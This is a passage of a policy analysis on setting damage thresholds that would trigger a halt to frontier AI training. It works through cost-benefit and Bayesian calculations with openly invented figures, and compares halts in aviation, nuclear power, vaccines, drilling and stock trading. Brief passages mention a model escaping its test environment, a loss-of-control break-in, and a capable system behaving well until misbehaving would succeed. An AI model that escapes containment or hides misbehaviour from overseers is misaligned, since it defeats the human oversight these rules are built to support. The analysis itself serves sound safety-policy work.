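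The Commission's test is the better starting point because an investigator can apply it by asking what would have happened if the system had worked properly. A halt rule should set out the test in full, state that a user's foreseeable mistake does not break the causal link, and allow statistical estimates, as in the ambulance example. Investigators can decide separately whether the fault lies in the model or in how a customer set it up, without changing the death count.

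### When to join measures with "or"

Under SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act, either harm to people or financial damage is enough to meet the threshold. NIS2 has a longer list of criteria, and any one of them is enough. DORA usually requires an incident to affect a critical service and also meet two thresholds.

If each measure detects a danger that the others miss, reaching the threshold on any one of them should be enough to trigger a halt. An engineered pathogen might kill hundreds of people before any service fails, and an attack on a power grid might leave millions without electricity before anyone can attribute a death to it. A rule that required both deaths and disruption would miss the pathogen and respond late to the attack.

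A rule that halts development when any one of several measures reaches its threshold will cause more false alarms than a rule with only one of those measures. If each of three measures has a 2% chance a year of triggering a needless halt, and the chances are independent, the combined chance is almost 6%. Each threshold therefore has to be high enough to justify a halt by itself. For example, $100 million of lost revenue is too low a threshold if the drafter wouldn't stop a company's training over that loss alone.

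Deaths alone can trigger a halt, and so can a long interruption of an essential service. Financial losses should trigger one alone only when they consist of property that the incident destroyed or that someone stole, which would still cover the fraud against the pensioners. Lost revenue and extra expenses accumulate too easily and are too hard to verify, so a rule should count them only together with another measure, such as a minimum number of people losing an essential service for a minimum time. A failure like CrowdStrike's would then lead to a halt only if it also disrupted hospitals or payments for long enough, however many billions the airlines lost.

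## Working out the level from the cost of halting too soon and too late

A drafter who has chosen what to measure still has to set the threshold. It should depend on the cost of a halt, the harm a halt could prevent, and how much an incident of that size reveals about future danger. The calculation is simple, but nobody knows the inputs well. In the examples below, every probability and dollar figure without a named source is an assumption, chosen to show how the result depends on the inputs.

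### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose an incident has just happened and a regulator must decide whether to halt the training of frontier models. Three quantities matter:

- p, the probability, given the incident, that further development is dangerous
- B, the loss that a halt would avert if it is
- C, the cost of halting, including the delay to useful products

A halt costs C whether or not the danger is real, but yields the benefit B only if it is. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a halt is worthwhile on average when p × B > C, or equivalently when p > C/B. If a halt costs $50 billion and could avert a loss of $500 billion, the regulator should halt once p exceeds 10%.

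When p is just above 10%, about nine in ten of the halts a regulator orders under this rule will be unnecessary. Halting is still worthwhile because the tenth halt prevents a loss ten times as large as the loss each halt causes.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the same comparison for a different purpose. Karnofsky wants to identify capabilities that should lead a developer to add costly safeguards, and to delay its work if the safeguards aren't ready. In principle, the safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delay. He looked for capabilities with a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe above $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one above $10 billion. For comparison, he cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did $10 billion in damage. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's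 president and discloses financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

His $100 billion is a possible future loss, so it helps to estimate B but can't serve as a severity threshold. It also doesn't justify every precaution. If B is $100 billion, a halt that costs $50 billion is worthwhile only when p exceeds 50%, which is far more than "nontrivial". For an equally effective safeguard that costs $1 billion, p only has to exceed 1%.

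Karnofsky also gives a reason to keep B modest for some dangers. If a model makes fraud easier, the first incidents might lead banks to spend more on detecting it, which would prevent much of the later damage without a halt. B should include only the loss that other measures would not have prevented.

Under the rule p > C/B, a dollar of loss counts the same in a small accident as in a huge disaster. Some regulators give disasters extra weight. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times less likely than one that kills ten, although it kills only ten times as many. A drafter who agrees with this approach should count very large losses at more than their dollar value, which raises B and justifies a halt at a lower p.

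Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their risk thresholds from other industries or countries, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people still ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. Their warning against relying on uncertain risk estimates alone also applies to p and B.

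### What an incident reveals about the danger

Before the incident, the regulator already had some view of the danger. Suppose it was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Bayes's rule gives the odds after the incident:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely such an incident is when development is dangerous as when it isn't. To go from a 5% probability of danger (odds of 1 to 19) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9), the regulator needs a ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. Given the harms of halting too soon and too late, an incident justifies a halt only if its ratio is at least that high.

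The formula doesn't include the amount of harm. Harm matters only to the extent that more harmful incidents are more likely when development is dangerous than when it is safe. Three examples, with invented probabilities, show how far an incident's harm can diverge from the evidence it gives of danger.

| Incident | Chance in a year if development is dangerous | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | p afterwards |
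|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with administrator rights deletes a hospital database and four people die, but an ordinary script would have done the same | 40% | 40% | 1 | 5% |
| A medical assistant recommends wrong doses and 200 people die | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 7% |
| A model escapes its test environment and hurts nobody | 30% | 3% | 10 | 34% |

Only the escape justifies a halt costing $50 billion. The medical assistant needs a recall, which costs far less than stopping all training.

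Harm can still be evidence of how dangerous a model is. A more dangerous model might do more damage before anyone stops it, because it can reach more systems or resist being switched off. If so, large losses will be relatively more common with dangerous models, and a severity threshold can pick them out. To set the threshold, a drafter needs to know how common losses of each size are.

### How often incidents would cross a threshold

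In many kinds of accident, a few huge losses make up most of the total. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. A common version is the power law, in which the number of incidents falls by the same factor each time the loss grows tenfold. The tail exponent sets that factor, and a smaller exponent means huge losses are relatively more common.

Suppose 100 AI incidents a year cause losses of at least $1 million, and the tail exponent is 0.8. The number of incidents a year that cause losses of at least x is then 100 × (x / $1 million)^−0.8. About 2.5 a year reach $100 million, and about 0.4 a year reach $1 billion. The table also gives results for two other exponents.

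| Tail exponent | Incidents a year of $100 million or more | Incidents a year of $1 billion or more | Chance that the first incident over $100 million reaches $100 billion | Chance that the first incident over $1 billion reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.03% | 0.4% |

With an exponent of 0.8, a threshold of $100 million would cause 2.5 halts a year. If each lasted four months, training would stop for ten months of the year. A threshold of $1 billion would cause far fewer halts, but the first incident to reach it would be about six times as likely to be a $100 billion catastrophe, which the halt would come too late to prevent.

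The exponent of 0.8 is based on an analogy with other kinds of loss. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected published estimates, including 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in banking. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found exponents below 1 for cyber losses between 2008 and 2020, across business sectors. When the exponent is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of past losses doesn't approach a stable value as data accumulate. A drafter therefore can't estimate the expected loss just by averaging the losses from incidents so far.

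In the 0.8 example, incidents of up to $100 billion would cost about $3.6 billion a year in total, so preventing them could hardly justify a $50 billion halt. The halt would be worth its cost only if the incident were a sign of something much worse than the usual pattern.

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", outliers too big to predict from the trend in smaller accidents. It puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at $170 billion. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows mathematically how a sudden jump in an AI system's behaviour could produce heavy-tailed damage. His result gives the conditions for such a jump, but not how often one would happen.

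Any fixed threshold becomes stricter as the use of AI grows. If use doubles every year and incidents rise in proportion, incidents will cross the same threshold eight times as often after three years. That would mean 20 halts a year at $100 million and about three a year at $1 billion. To keep halts as rare as before, the drafter would have to multiply the threshold by 13. Raising a $1 billion threshold to about $13 billion would increase the chance that the first incident over it was a $100 billion catastrophe from 2.5% to 20%.

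### From the assumptions to a level

To combine the two calculations, suppose the exponent is 0.8 if development is safe and 0.6 if it's dangerous, and that in both cases 100 incidents a year cause at least $1 million in damage each. The regulator checks whether any incident in the past year reached the threshold.

An incident causing at least $100 million in damage is almost certain whether development is dangerous (99.8%) or safe (92%). The ratio of these chances is only 1.1, so such an incident is almost no evidence of danger. At $1 billion the chances are 80% and 33%, a ratio of 2.4. At $10 billion they are 33% and 6%, a ratio of 5.4. The required ratio of 2.1 corresponds to a threshold of about $700 million.

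| Assumption changed | Ratio needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | $0.7 billion |
| The regulator begins at 8% instead of 5% | 1.3 | $0.2 billion |
| The regulator begins at 2% instead of 5% | 5.4 | $10 billion |
| Eight times as many incidents of every size | 2.1 | $8 billion |

The first result is close to the $1 billion in California's SB 53, but only by coincidence, because the inputs are invented. The range of results is more informative. Two people who agree on the cost of a halt and the size of the disaster, but put the probability of disaster before the incident at 2% and 8%, would set thresholds that differ by a factor of 50. Legislators who argue about $100 million versus $1 billion may be disagreeing about how dangerous AI was before the incident.

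### What the data and forecasts can supply

Nobody seems to have published a reliable distribution of losses from AI incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a large collection of incidents from news reports, classifies them by intention, timing, risk level and type. A lack of capability or robustness accounts for about 20% of them, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm for 18%. A loss distribution also needs the size of the loss from each incident, which these labels don't give. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, takes its scale of losses from records of cyberattacks and software failures, but declines to estimate real claim rates for AI agents from them.

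*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. These figures fit the assumption that incidents double every year.

The largest losses seem to be rising, however. Trout and colleagues' example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false claims by its AI search feature that had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If severe losses are also becoming a larger share of incidents, a fixed threshold will be crossed even more often than the doubling implies. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong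 conclusions. Many of them also work for insurers, who would gain from more demand for AI cover.

Past losses also reveal little about new kinds of events. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that even a very simple loss model requires someone to specify how the losses would be distributed if the event happened. Nobody has the records to do that for a biological weapon designed with AI.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record) gave 70%. Both groups thought that if one happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 16% to 18% chance by 2031. Because 50 deaths is a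 far lower threshold than $100 billion in damage, this is close to a forecast of when a halt rule set at 50 deaths would first apply.

In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. That dollar threshold is lower than the survey's, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. For 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the chance was 40%. With a tail exponent of 0.8, one $1 billion incident in 69 would reach $200 billion, so the forecasters either expected a much heavier tail or thought the death threshold would be reached first.

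In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the estimates cover 2025 to 2030, and the one for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. That is higher than the other survey's estimate for all AI events by 2031, even though a million deaths is 20,000 times the other survey's 50. The difference may be partly because the MIT survey counted intangible harms.

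These forecasts don't directly measure the probability that development is dangerous, but they differ so much that a drafter can't confidently defend 5% over 2% or 8%, so the threshold in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Whether to learn by waiting or by going ahead

A halt also affects how much people learn about the danger. Two economic models deal with this, though both are about how fast society should adopt a technology, not about training.

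*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some industries may be unable to go back to the old one. People learn about the risk as time passes, however little they use the technology, and each year without a disaster makes them more optimistic. In this model, it's best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

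A technology that promises faster growth should often be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. The damage it could do grows along with its capabilities, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through real use. His model has two periods. With no learning, society should go ahead if the probability of harm is below b/d, the benefit divided by the damage. This has the same form as C/B. With a benefit of $50 billion, damage of $500 billion and a second period that counts for 90% as much as the first, his formulas give these limits:

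- **No learning:** go ahead below 10%.
- **Learning through use, and society can reverse the adoption:** go ahead below 21%, because the first period shows whether to continue.
- **Learning through use, and society can't reverse it:** go ahead fully only below 5.5%, adopt partially up to 14%, and not at all above that.

The same costs therefore justify a threshold four times as high when society can undo its choice. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so the threshold for halting open-weight releases should be lower than the one for halting the release of a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers.

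A training halt loses little information if investigators can find the fault by studying the existing model, as Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption suggests. If the fault appears only in a more capable model, a halt delays both the danger and the discovery of the fault.

Neither model can produce a severity threshold, because neither includes warnings of different sizes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the first bad news is the disaster itself. In another paper, Gans argues that rules applied after the harm, particularly liability, often work better than restrictions imposed beforehand. Liability works for losses the developer can pay, but it offers little protection against losses larger than the company's assets.

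### Whether any damage is already too late

Some researchers think a rule that halts development only after damage occurs will fail in the cases that matter most. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the hardest problems in aligning AI with human interests are likely to appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the United States and China to lead a halt that could last decades.

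This argument claims that dangerous development may cause no more small incidents than safe development, so the likelihood ratio for a damaging incident is close to 1. It also claims that B is enormous, which would be enough to justify a halt by itself. If the regulator begins at 5% and a halt costs $50 billion, a halt is worthwhile without any incident once B exceeds $1 trillion. That is about 70,000 deaths at the $14.2 million per life that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses.

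Anyone who accepts a 5% chance of a worse disaster, and thinks a $50 billion halt would avert it, should therefore want the halt now. A severity threshold for halting makes sense only to people who doubt one of those claims. The easiest claim to doubt is that a $50 billion halt would be enough. A pause of a few months is unlikely to solve the problems that Scher and colleagues describe, and a halt of several decades would cost far more. Scher and colleagues accept that such a long halt would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

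The first claim is harder to judge. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term "warning shots" for early failures that alert people to the problem. It gives reasons to expect fewer warning shots as systems become more capable, even if safety methods have not improved. For example, a system that can plan might behave well until misbehaving is likely to succeed. A long period without failures would then be weak evidence of safety, contrary to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption.

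Warnings could also come too close to the disaster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if AI systems rapidly improve AI, institutions will have much less time to adapt. A later halt averts less of the loss, so B falls while officials are still establishing the death toll.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that catastrophe could also build up gradually, with smaller harms weakening society's systems until a modest shock sets off a chain of failures. Earlier damage could then trigger a halt, but each harm might fall below the threshold, so the rule would have to add up the damage from related incidents. The forecasters in the 2026 survey most often expected major harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which can easily happen on a small scale first.

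Even a loss of control can give a warning, as the Hugging Face break-in did, though only a separate trigger for loss of control would have caught it. So the objection is convincing against a rule that relies on damage alone, but much weaker against a rule with both triggers, because the damage threshold can still catch misuse and accidents.

### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

Opponents of halts argue instead that C is larger than it looks, because a halt delays new medicines and other benefits as well as profits, and that B is smaller, because a foreign rival would build the dangerous system anyway.

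A rival can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose a rival's work would still cause 60% of the expected loss after a national halt. The halt then averts $200 billion instead of $500 billion, and the regulator should halt only if p exceeds 25%. The incident has to be 6.3 times as likely in the dangerous case, which raises the threshold in the example from $700 million to about $18 billion. The first incident to reach that threshold has a one-in-four chance of being a $100 billion catastrophe. A drafter who fully accepts the argument about rivals therefore ends up with a rule that will probably apply too late to be useful.

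The argument's weight depends mainly on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A two-month halt would use up part of that lead, and a year-long halt would use up all of it. The lost benefits don't rule out a short halt either. If AI's benefits will continue for decades, a delay of a few months forfeits only a small share of them, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But even a short delay could harm a patient who needs a new medicine this year, so a drafter should still count it in C.

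A drafter shouldn't assume that foreign companies will follow a national halt, even after a severe incident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race to build human-level AI. In the model, a warning shot is unlikely to change the race decisively, and can even speed it up, unless it also changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. An incident might do that if it were severe enough for regulators to make developers liable for the harm.

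If the rival country agrees to stop as well, a halt averts the full $500 billion and the threshold in the example falls back to $700 million. The same incident could justify a joint halt by the United States and China but not a halt by the United States alone, so a treaty should have a lower threshold than a national law.

### Repeated false alarms

In the example, a $700 million threshold would still halt safe development about every two years. Enough of these false alarms would discredit the rule, as Alaga and Schuett warned.

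A drafter can add this damage to the rule's credibility to the calculation. Suppose that each false alarm does $20 billion of harm by making the next justified halt less likely to happen. The regulator should then halt if p exceeds (50 + 20) / (500 + 20), or 13.5%, instead of 10%. The required ratio rises from 2.1 to 3.0, and the threshold rises from $700 million to about $1.7 billion. This effect is smaller than that of rivals or of the regulator's starting probability. Each false alarm would have to do $100 billion of harm to raise the required ratio to 6.3, the level it reached with a rival.

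Shortening halts would limit the cost of false alarms more than raising the threshold would. Suppose a one-month pause costs $4 billion and lets investigators establish for certain whether the incident reveals a wider danger. If it does, the regulator orders the full halt, with a net gain of $450 billion. The short pause is worthwhile if p, the probability that the incident reveals a wider danger, exceeds 4/450, or 0.9%. If investigators would recognise a real danger only half the time, p would still need to exceed only 1.8%.

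By that calculation, even the hospital incident might justify a short pause, since it leaves p at 5%. But if investigators already know that an ordinary script would have deleted the same database, they will probably learn nothing from another month of work on the model, and the $4 billion is wasted. A short pause makes sense when the cause is still unclear and the evidence is in the model. The amount of damage matters less at this stage, so the severity threshold could be low for a short pause and much higher for the long halt.

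## What halts in other industries cost and prevented

Aviation, nuclear power, medicine, oil and finance have all halted activities after an accident or a warning sign, and researchers have since measured some of the costs. The table compares six of these halts. Only the stock market had a binding numerical threshold for halting.

| Halt | Harm when it began | Level written beforehand | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
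|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 346 deaths in two crashes | Risk guidelines, not binding | All flights of the model | 20 months in the US | New software, tests and pilot training |
| Boeing 737-9 MAX, 2024 | 8 minor injuries | The same kind of guidelines | 171 planes with the same door plug | About 3 weeks | Inspection of each plane |
| Japan's nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three meltdowns and a mass evacuation | None | Every reactor in the country, in stages | Years | New safety standards and local consent |
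| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | 6 clotting cases, including 1 death | None | Use of the vaccine in the US | 10 days | A review and a new warning |
| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | 11 deaths and a continuing oil spill | None | New drilling in deep water, but not existing production | 4½ months | New drilling rules |
| US share trading, March 2020 | A 7% fall in share prices | 7%, binding | All share trading | 15 minutes, on four days | The end of the 15 minutes |

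### The 737 MAX: one halt after 346 deaths and one after none

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had made the plane's MCAS software keep pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reminded pilots how to correct such a dive and let other 737 MAX planes keep flying.

The FAA also estimated the risk of doing so. Its method, called TARAM, multiplies how often a fault occurs by the chance that it causes a crash and the number of people a crash would kill. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that in December 2018 the FAA predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 planes if the software was not fixed. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

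The danger before July looked much smaller than those totals suggest. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes that each fly for 30 years is one crash per 9,600 plane-years. At that rate, about 400 planes flying for another seven months had about a 2.4% chance of a crash before the fix.

But the FAA had assumed that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test. If one pilot in ten would respond wrongly, the chance of a crash before July rises to about 22%.

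In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". On 10 March a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people.

Even then, the United States took three days to ground the plane, and every other country acted first, according to KTVZ. FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended a grounding because the two crashes looked similar, but officials wanted to work through the raw data first. One engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow, NBC San Diego reports. An official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The FAA finished a further risk analysis on 12 March and grounded the plane the next day, according to FlightGlobal.

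By late January 2020, just over halfway through the grounding, Boeing put the total cost of the crisis at $18.6 billion (*Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). The benefit is harder to estimate. If the 25% risk of a crash per 60 days was right and would have stayed constant for 20 months, about three more planes would have crashed, killing nearly 600 people. At the $14.2 million per life that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses, those deaths come to a loss of about $8 billion.

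This does not show that the grounding cost more than it was worth. Boeing's figure includes compensation to airlines, which is a loss to Boeing but a gain to them. Even without the grounding, many passengers would have refused to board the plane, so Boeing would have lost much of the money.

The grounding lasted so long partly because investigators kept finding more problems to fix. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight computers at once, the FAA audited and flight-tested it, and pilots from several countries tried the new training. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022) still required corrective work on each existing plane before it could fly again.

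The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at about 14,800 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, the accident investigators' summary. The next day the FAA grounded the 171 planes with the same plug. It let them fly again after about three weeks, once airlines had inspected each one. Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation.

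The blowout was a near miss, since a passenger beside the hole could easily have died. It was also good evidence of a wider fault. Airlines found loose bolts on other planes, and investigators found that Boeing's factory had sent out the Alaska plane without the four bolts that hold the plug. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* traces the accident to the way Boeing ran its factory. Inspecting the grounded planes could not fix the factory's problems, so the FAA also stopped Boeing from increasing production.

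### Japan's reactors and the deaths from dearer electricity

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and three reactors melted down. Nobody died of acute radiation exposure, but the authorities evacuated well over 100,000 people, and many frail patients died during or after the move.

After the accident, Japan's prime minister asked one plant on a dangerous fault to stop. Operators shut the other reactors for routine inspections and then couldn't get permission to restart them, because the government had added safety tests and local leaders withheld their consent. By May 2012 all of Japan's reactors were off, although no single order had closed them and Japan had no rule that an accident of a given size would close other plants. Two ran again for about a year, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015, under a new regulator with stricter standards. By the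 end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted.

Power companies replaced the lost electricity with imported fossil fuels, which raised prices by as much as 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether the higher prices killed people. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. The economists compared how electricity use changed with prices across regions, then how deaths in very cold weather changed as heating became more expensive.

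"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" estimates that the rise in electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear plants following the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities. Those cities hold 28% of the population, so if the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, the total would be about 4,600. The paper cites estimates of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and 130 eventual deaths from radiation, and concludes that stopping nuclear production killed more people than the accident.

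This comparison can't settle whether the halt was a mistake, because the halt could only have prevented deaths from another accident. Suppose a second accident had been as bad as the first, which one of the studies in the previous section put at $170 billion. At $14.2 million per life, that is equivalent to about 12,000 deaths, on top of nearly 1,400 actual ones. To justify 4,600 deaths from higher electricity prices, the chance of such an accident over the four years would have had to be about one in three. That is very high for reactors that had run for decades with one such disaster, and including the cost of the imported fuel would raise it further.

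The estimate of 4,600 deaths is uncertain. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studied the government's campaigns to save electricity after the accident. It also found extra deaths, but mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. It attributed most of the fall in electricity use to motives other than price. If that is right, Neidell and colleagues may have attributed some of the campaigns' effect to prices. But the campaigns were a response to the power shortage, so these deaths should also be counted as results of the halt. Neither estimate includes deaths from air pollution caused by burning extra fossil fuel.

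The argument for closing only some plants was much stronger. In 2024 the regulator refused to let one reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. A few months of checks might have identified the plants most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis, and the safer ones could have reopened years earlier.

### The ten-day vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, two US health agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine. Six women who had received it had developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and one of them had died. Nearly seven million people had received the vaccine, so the known rate was just under one case per million doses.

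The agencies had no numerical trigger. They acted because the pattern of symptoms was unusual and resembled cases in Europe after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a similar technology. They also wanted to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make these patients worse, and this warning was useful whatever the review found.

During the pause, known clotting cases rose to 15, including three deaths, as doctors learned what to look for. The government's vaccine advisers then estimated that resuming vaccination for all adults would cause about 26 clotting cases over six months and prevent roughly 600 to 1,400 Covid deaths. The agencies ended the pause on 23 April and added a warning to the label.

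At that rate, ten days without the vaccine would have led to about 30 to 80 more deaths if nobody had taken another vaccine instead. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were widely available by then, so the real number was probably much lower.

The larger worry was that a pause would put people off vaccines in general. The health research group KFF found in late April that 46% of Americans were confident in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's safety, compared with 69% for each of the other two vaccines. But the share who had been vaccinated or wanted a dose as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61% in March to 64% in April. The pause seems to have damaged confidence in one product far more than in vaccination. Daily vaccinations began to fall in mid-April, but by then most people who were keen to have a dose had already had one, so the timing is weak evidence that the pause caused the decline.

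Later evidence supports the decision to pause. By March 2022 officials had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and the rate was more than three times as high as the one known when the pause began. The Food and Drug Administration then restricted the vaccine to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take a different one.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. Five weeks later, with the well still leaking, the Interior Department suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. This stopped work at 33 exploratory wells, while wells already producing oil continued to operate.

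No rule required a moratorium after 11 deaths or an oil spill of any particular size. A federal judge blocked the moratorium in June because the department had not explained why one company's failure made every deepwater rig dangerous. The department issued a new suspension with more reasons in July. It lifted that suspension in October, seven weeks early, after writing stricter rules for well design and for the equipment that seals a well in an emergency. It did not issue the first new permit for a well of the suspended kind until February 2011, so in practice the halt lasted about nine months.

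Forecasts of the job losses varied widely. An internal Interior Department estimate put them at about 23,000. The economist Joseph Mason, in work that an oil industry group promoted, predicted a loss of about 8,200 jobs in the Gulf region and 12,000 nationwide. In September a federal report put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000. According to the report, many rig owners had kept their crews and used the time for maintenance.

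*The Labor Market Effects of the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Moratorium* (Aldy, 2014) compared Gulf Coast counties with similar places elsewhere. Employment and wages rose in the most oil-dependent parts of coastal Louisiana and fell on part of Florida's Gulf coast, where the spill hurt tourism. Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium, so the moratorium may have destroyed jobs that BP's clean-up spending replaced. Even so, the forecasts of economic disaster in Louisiana were wrong, and a drafter should be wary of similar forecasts from AI developers.

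The benefit of the drilling halt is unknown, because nobody can tell whether another well would have blown out during those months. In 2011, the presidential commission on the spill concluded that the spill's root causes were systemic and could recur without reform. That finding supports halting other companies' wells as well as BP's, but it doesn't show that every suspended well was unsafe.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

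A circuit breaker halts all share trading once an index has fallen by a set amount since the previous day's close, so nobody has to judge how serious the fall is or what caused it. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. They have since changed the first trigger level three times.

| In force from | First trigger | What prompted the next change |
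|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow, then about 12% | Share prices rose, so 250 points became a small fall |
| 1997 | 350 points | A halt in October 1997 after a fall of only 4.5% |
| 1998 | 10% | The "flash crash" of May 2010, a fall of about 9% that triggered no halt |
| 2013 | 7% of the S&P 500, a broader index | No change since |

The 1997 halt was a clear false alarm. Regulators had designed the rule for something like the 1987 crash, but the Dow had more than tripled since 1988. Trading stopped twice that day and the market closed early, and the next day the index regained more than half its loss. A severity threshold fixed in dollars would become outdated in the same way.

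Opponents of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so bring it about. The evidence is mixed, though Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders sped up their trading before the 1997 halts. In January 2016 China's exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after 7%. Prices reached both levels on the first day and again three days later, when the fall from 5% to 7% took only a minute or two of trading. China suspended the system after four days.

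In March 2020, as Covid spread, US trading halted on four days. A group of exchanges and financial firms studied these halts and found no significant magnet effect, though its members had helped design the system. The wider gap between US levels may explain part of the difference. The first halt came at a 7% fall and the second would have come at 13%, so traders had less reason to rush after the first.

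If a rule counted deaths over a year and the total was close to the limit, an AI developer might also rush to finish a training run or release a model before another accident triggered a halt.

### Which halts were false alarms and which came late

Nobody can observe the accidents that a halt prevented, so the best available evidence is usually what investigators later found when they examined whatever had been halted. Even a halt after a terrible incident can turn out to be a false alarm.

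On that evidence, the 2019 grounding came late. The fault that caused the first crash was in every 737 MAX, and a grounding in November 2018 would have saved the 157 people on the second plane. In both the 2024 grounding and the vaccine pause, the danger turned out to extend beyond the first known cases, so neither was a false alarm. Japan's shutdown and the drilling moratorium also responded to real dangers, but they probably stopped more activity than necessary. Japan's shutdown also lasted far too long.

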